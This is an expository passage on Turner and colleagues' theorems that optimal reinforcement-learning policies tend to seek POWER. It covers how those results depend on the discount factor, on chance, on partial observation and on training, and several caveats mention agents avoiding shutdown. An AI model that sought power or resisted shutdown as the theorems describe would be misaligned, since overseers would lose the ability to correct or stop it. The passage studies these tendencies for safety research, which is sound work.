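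At states that are not forks, the action that leads to less POWER can be optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe a state from which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, with uniformly distributed rewards and a discount factor of one. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

In a simple environment, an agent can go from the start to X or Y. From X, it can stay or move to Y. From Y, it must go to one of two terminal states, U or V. An agent in X can therefore reach three recurrent state distributions (staying forever in X, U or V), and an agent in Y can reach two (staying forever in U or V).

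| | Go to X first | Go to Y first |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state at γ = 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of reward functions for which the move is average-optimal | all | 2/3 |
| Share for which it is optimal when γ is close to one | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Going to X is always average-optimal, because the agent can still reach every long-run outcome from there. But if U or V has the highest reward of the three, going through X delays the agent by one step, so it collects X's reward once in place of one step of the higher reward. For any discount factor close enough to one, this is worse than going straight to Y. Going to X is strictly better only when X is the best place to stay.

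The two measures disagree because POWER averages how much the agent gains, while the share of reward functions counts only how often it gains. When X is the best place, an agent that goes to Y loses some reward at every later step. When U or V is best, an agent that goes through X loses less than one unit of reward in total. An agent with a discount factor close to one that had to move before learning its reward function would go to X. An agent that already knew its reward function would usually go to Y.

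### From average reward to discount factors near one

The theorems about where agents end up concern average reward, which an agent with a discount factor γ below one doesn't exactly maximise. Successive versions of the paper relate discounting to average reward differently. The first, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, covered only deterministic environments. In the abstract of a later version, which allowed for chance, Turner and colleagues stated that optimal policies head for larger sets of potential terminal states "when the discount rate is sufficiently close to 1". In the text, they proved this only for average reward and left the connection to discount rates near 1 for future work. They also conjectured that optimal policies with a discount factor near one tend to seek power by accumulating resources.

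In a still later version, Turner and colleagues changed the phrase in the abstract to "when maximizing average reward", which matches the theorems. They kept the words "potential terminal states", although the theorems cover loops of any length and one-state cycles that the agent can leave.

POWER is continuous in γ up to and including γ = 1, because the derivatives of the normalised visit distributions are bounded. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does at every discount factor close enough to 1.

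How close the discount factor must be to one depends on the environment. Suppose that one action leads to a state with two terminal states a step away, and another leads to a path of 100 states with nine terminal states at its end. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 at any discount factor. The start of the path has a POWER of ½ + 0.4γ⁹⁹, since the agent has no choices on the way. That is about 0.65 at γ = 0.99, 0.86 at γ = 0.999, and 9/10 at γ = 1. The first action therefore seeks more POWER when γ is below about 0.991, and the second does when γ is above it.

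Almost every reward function has a single best recurrent state distribution from a given start, and a Blackwell-optimal policy must produce it. So when rewards come from a continuous distribution, the tendency of average-optimal policies to end up in larger sets also holds in the limit of discounted optimality. Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies can still differ in their first moves, as the environment with X and Y shows.

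At a fixed discount factor below one, some reward functions still favour a different outcome. Turner and colleagues prove that the probability of such reward functions, under any fixed distribution, shrinks to zero as γ approaches one. The proof uses the fact that each reward function's optimal policies change only finitely many times as γ increases, and it does not show how fast the probability shrinks.

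A low discount factor doesn't rule out any behaviour. Given a reward function and its optimal policies at one discount factor between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at any other discount factor in that range. So with suitable rewards, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can avoid shutdown in every situation where an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would. The theorems at γ = 1 concern how many reward functions favour a behaviour, and that number can change with γ even though the set of possible behaviours doesn't.

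### Chance, partial observation and trained policies

Relabelling states can change which states have which shares in a distribution, but not the shares themselves. This makes the theorems hard to apply when transition probabilities are irregular. In the three-choice example, the shares are 1 for "stop", 1/2 and 1/2 for "go", and 1/4 and 3/4 for "gamble". No relabelling turns any of these into another, so Theorem 6.13 can't be used to compare them. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply either, because O is the only one-state cycle that the agent can reach from the start with certainty. With uniform random rewards, "stop" is average-optimal for about 35 per cent of reward functions, "go" for 34 per cent and "gamble" for 31 per cent. The terminal state is the most likely single outcome, but the agent avoids it for about 65 per cent of reward functions.

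Turner and colleagues say that irregular randomness in an environment limits their results, and they hope for a version that covers sets of recurrent state distributions that are almost copies of each other. The results apply more easily in regular environments. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, for example, its recurrent state distributions within the rooms fall into three matching sets, one per room.

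The theorems also assume that the agent knows which state it is in, but most real tasks are only partly observable. An agent that can't tell some states apart may need to act at random or use memory, so the distributions for fixed, non-random policies no longer include everything it could usefully do.

The theorems also assume that the policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter using an environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From one state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. From a second state, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has POWER of 3/4 in the second state and 2/3 in the first. But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so in practice it can reach only one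 outcome from the second state and two from the first. If we measure POWER by the policies that the agent can actually find, the second state has 1/2 and the first still has 2/3.

Even a very capable agent may not pursue the reward function used in its training, because training uses rewards to adjust a policy, and the resulting policy need not seek those rewards in new situations. In a footnote to the later version, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well, which is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not. When it is not, the theorems would apply to the agent's actual goals, provided that a reward for each state can represent those goals and the agent pursues them optimally.

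Counting shuffles gives every arrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers don't choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The theorems can't settle this, because they give the number of arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown, not the chance that a designer picks one of the others.

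The theorems also don't involve other agents. POWER measures one agent's options in a fixed environment, so an increase need not come at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.
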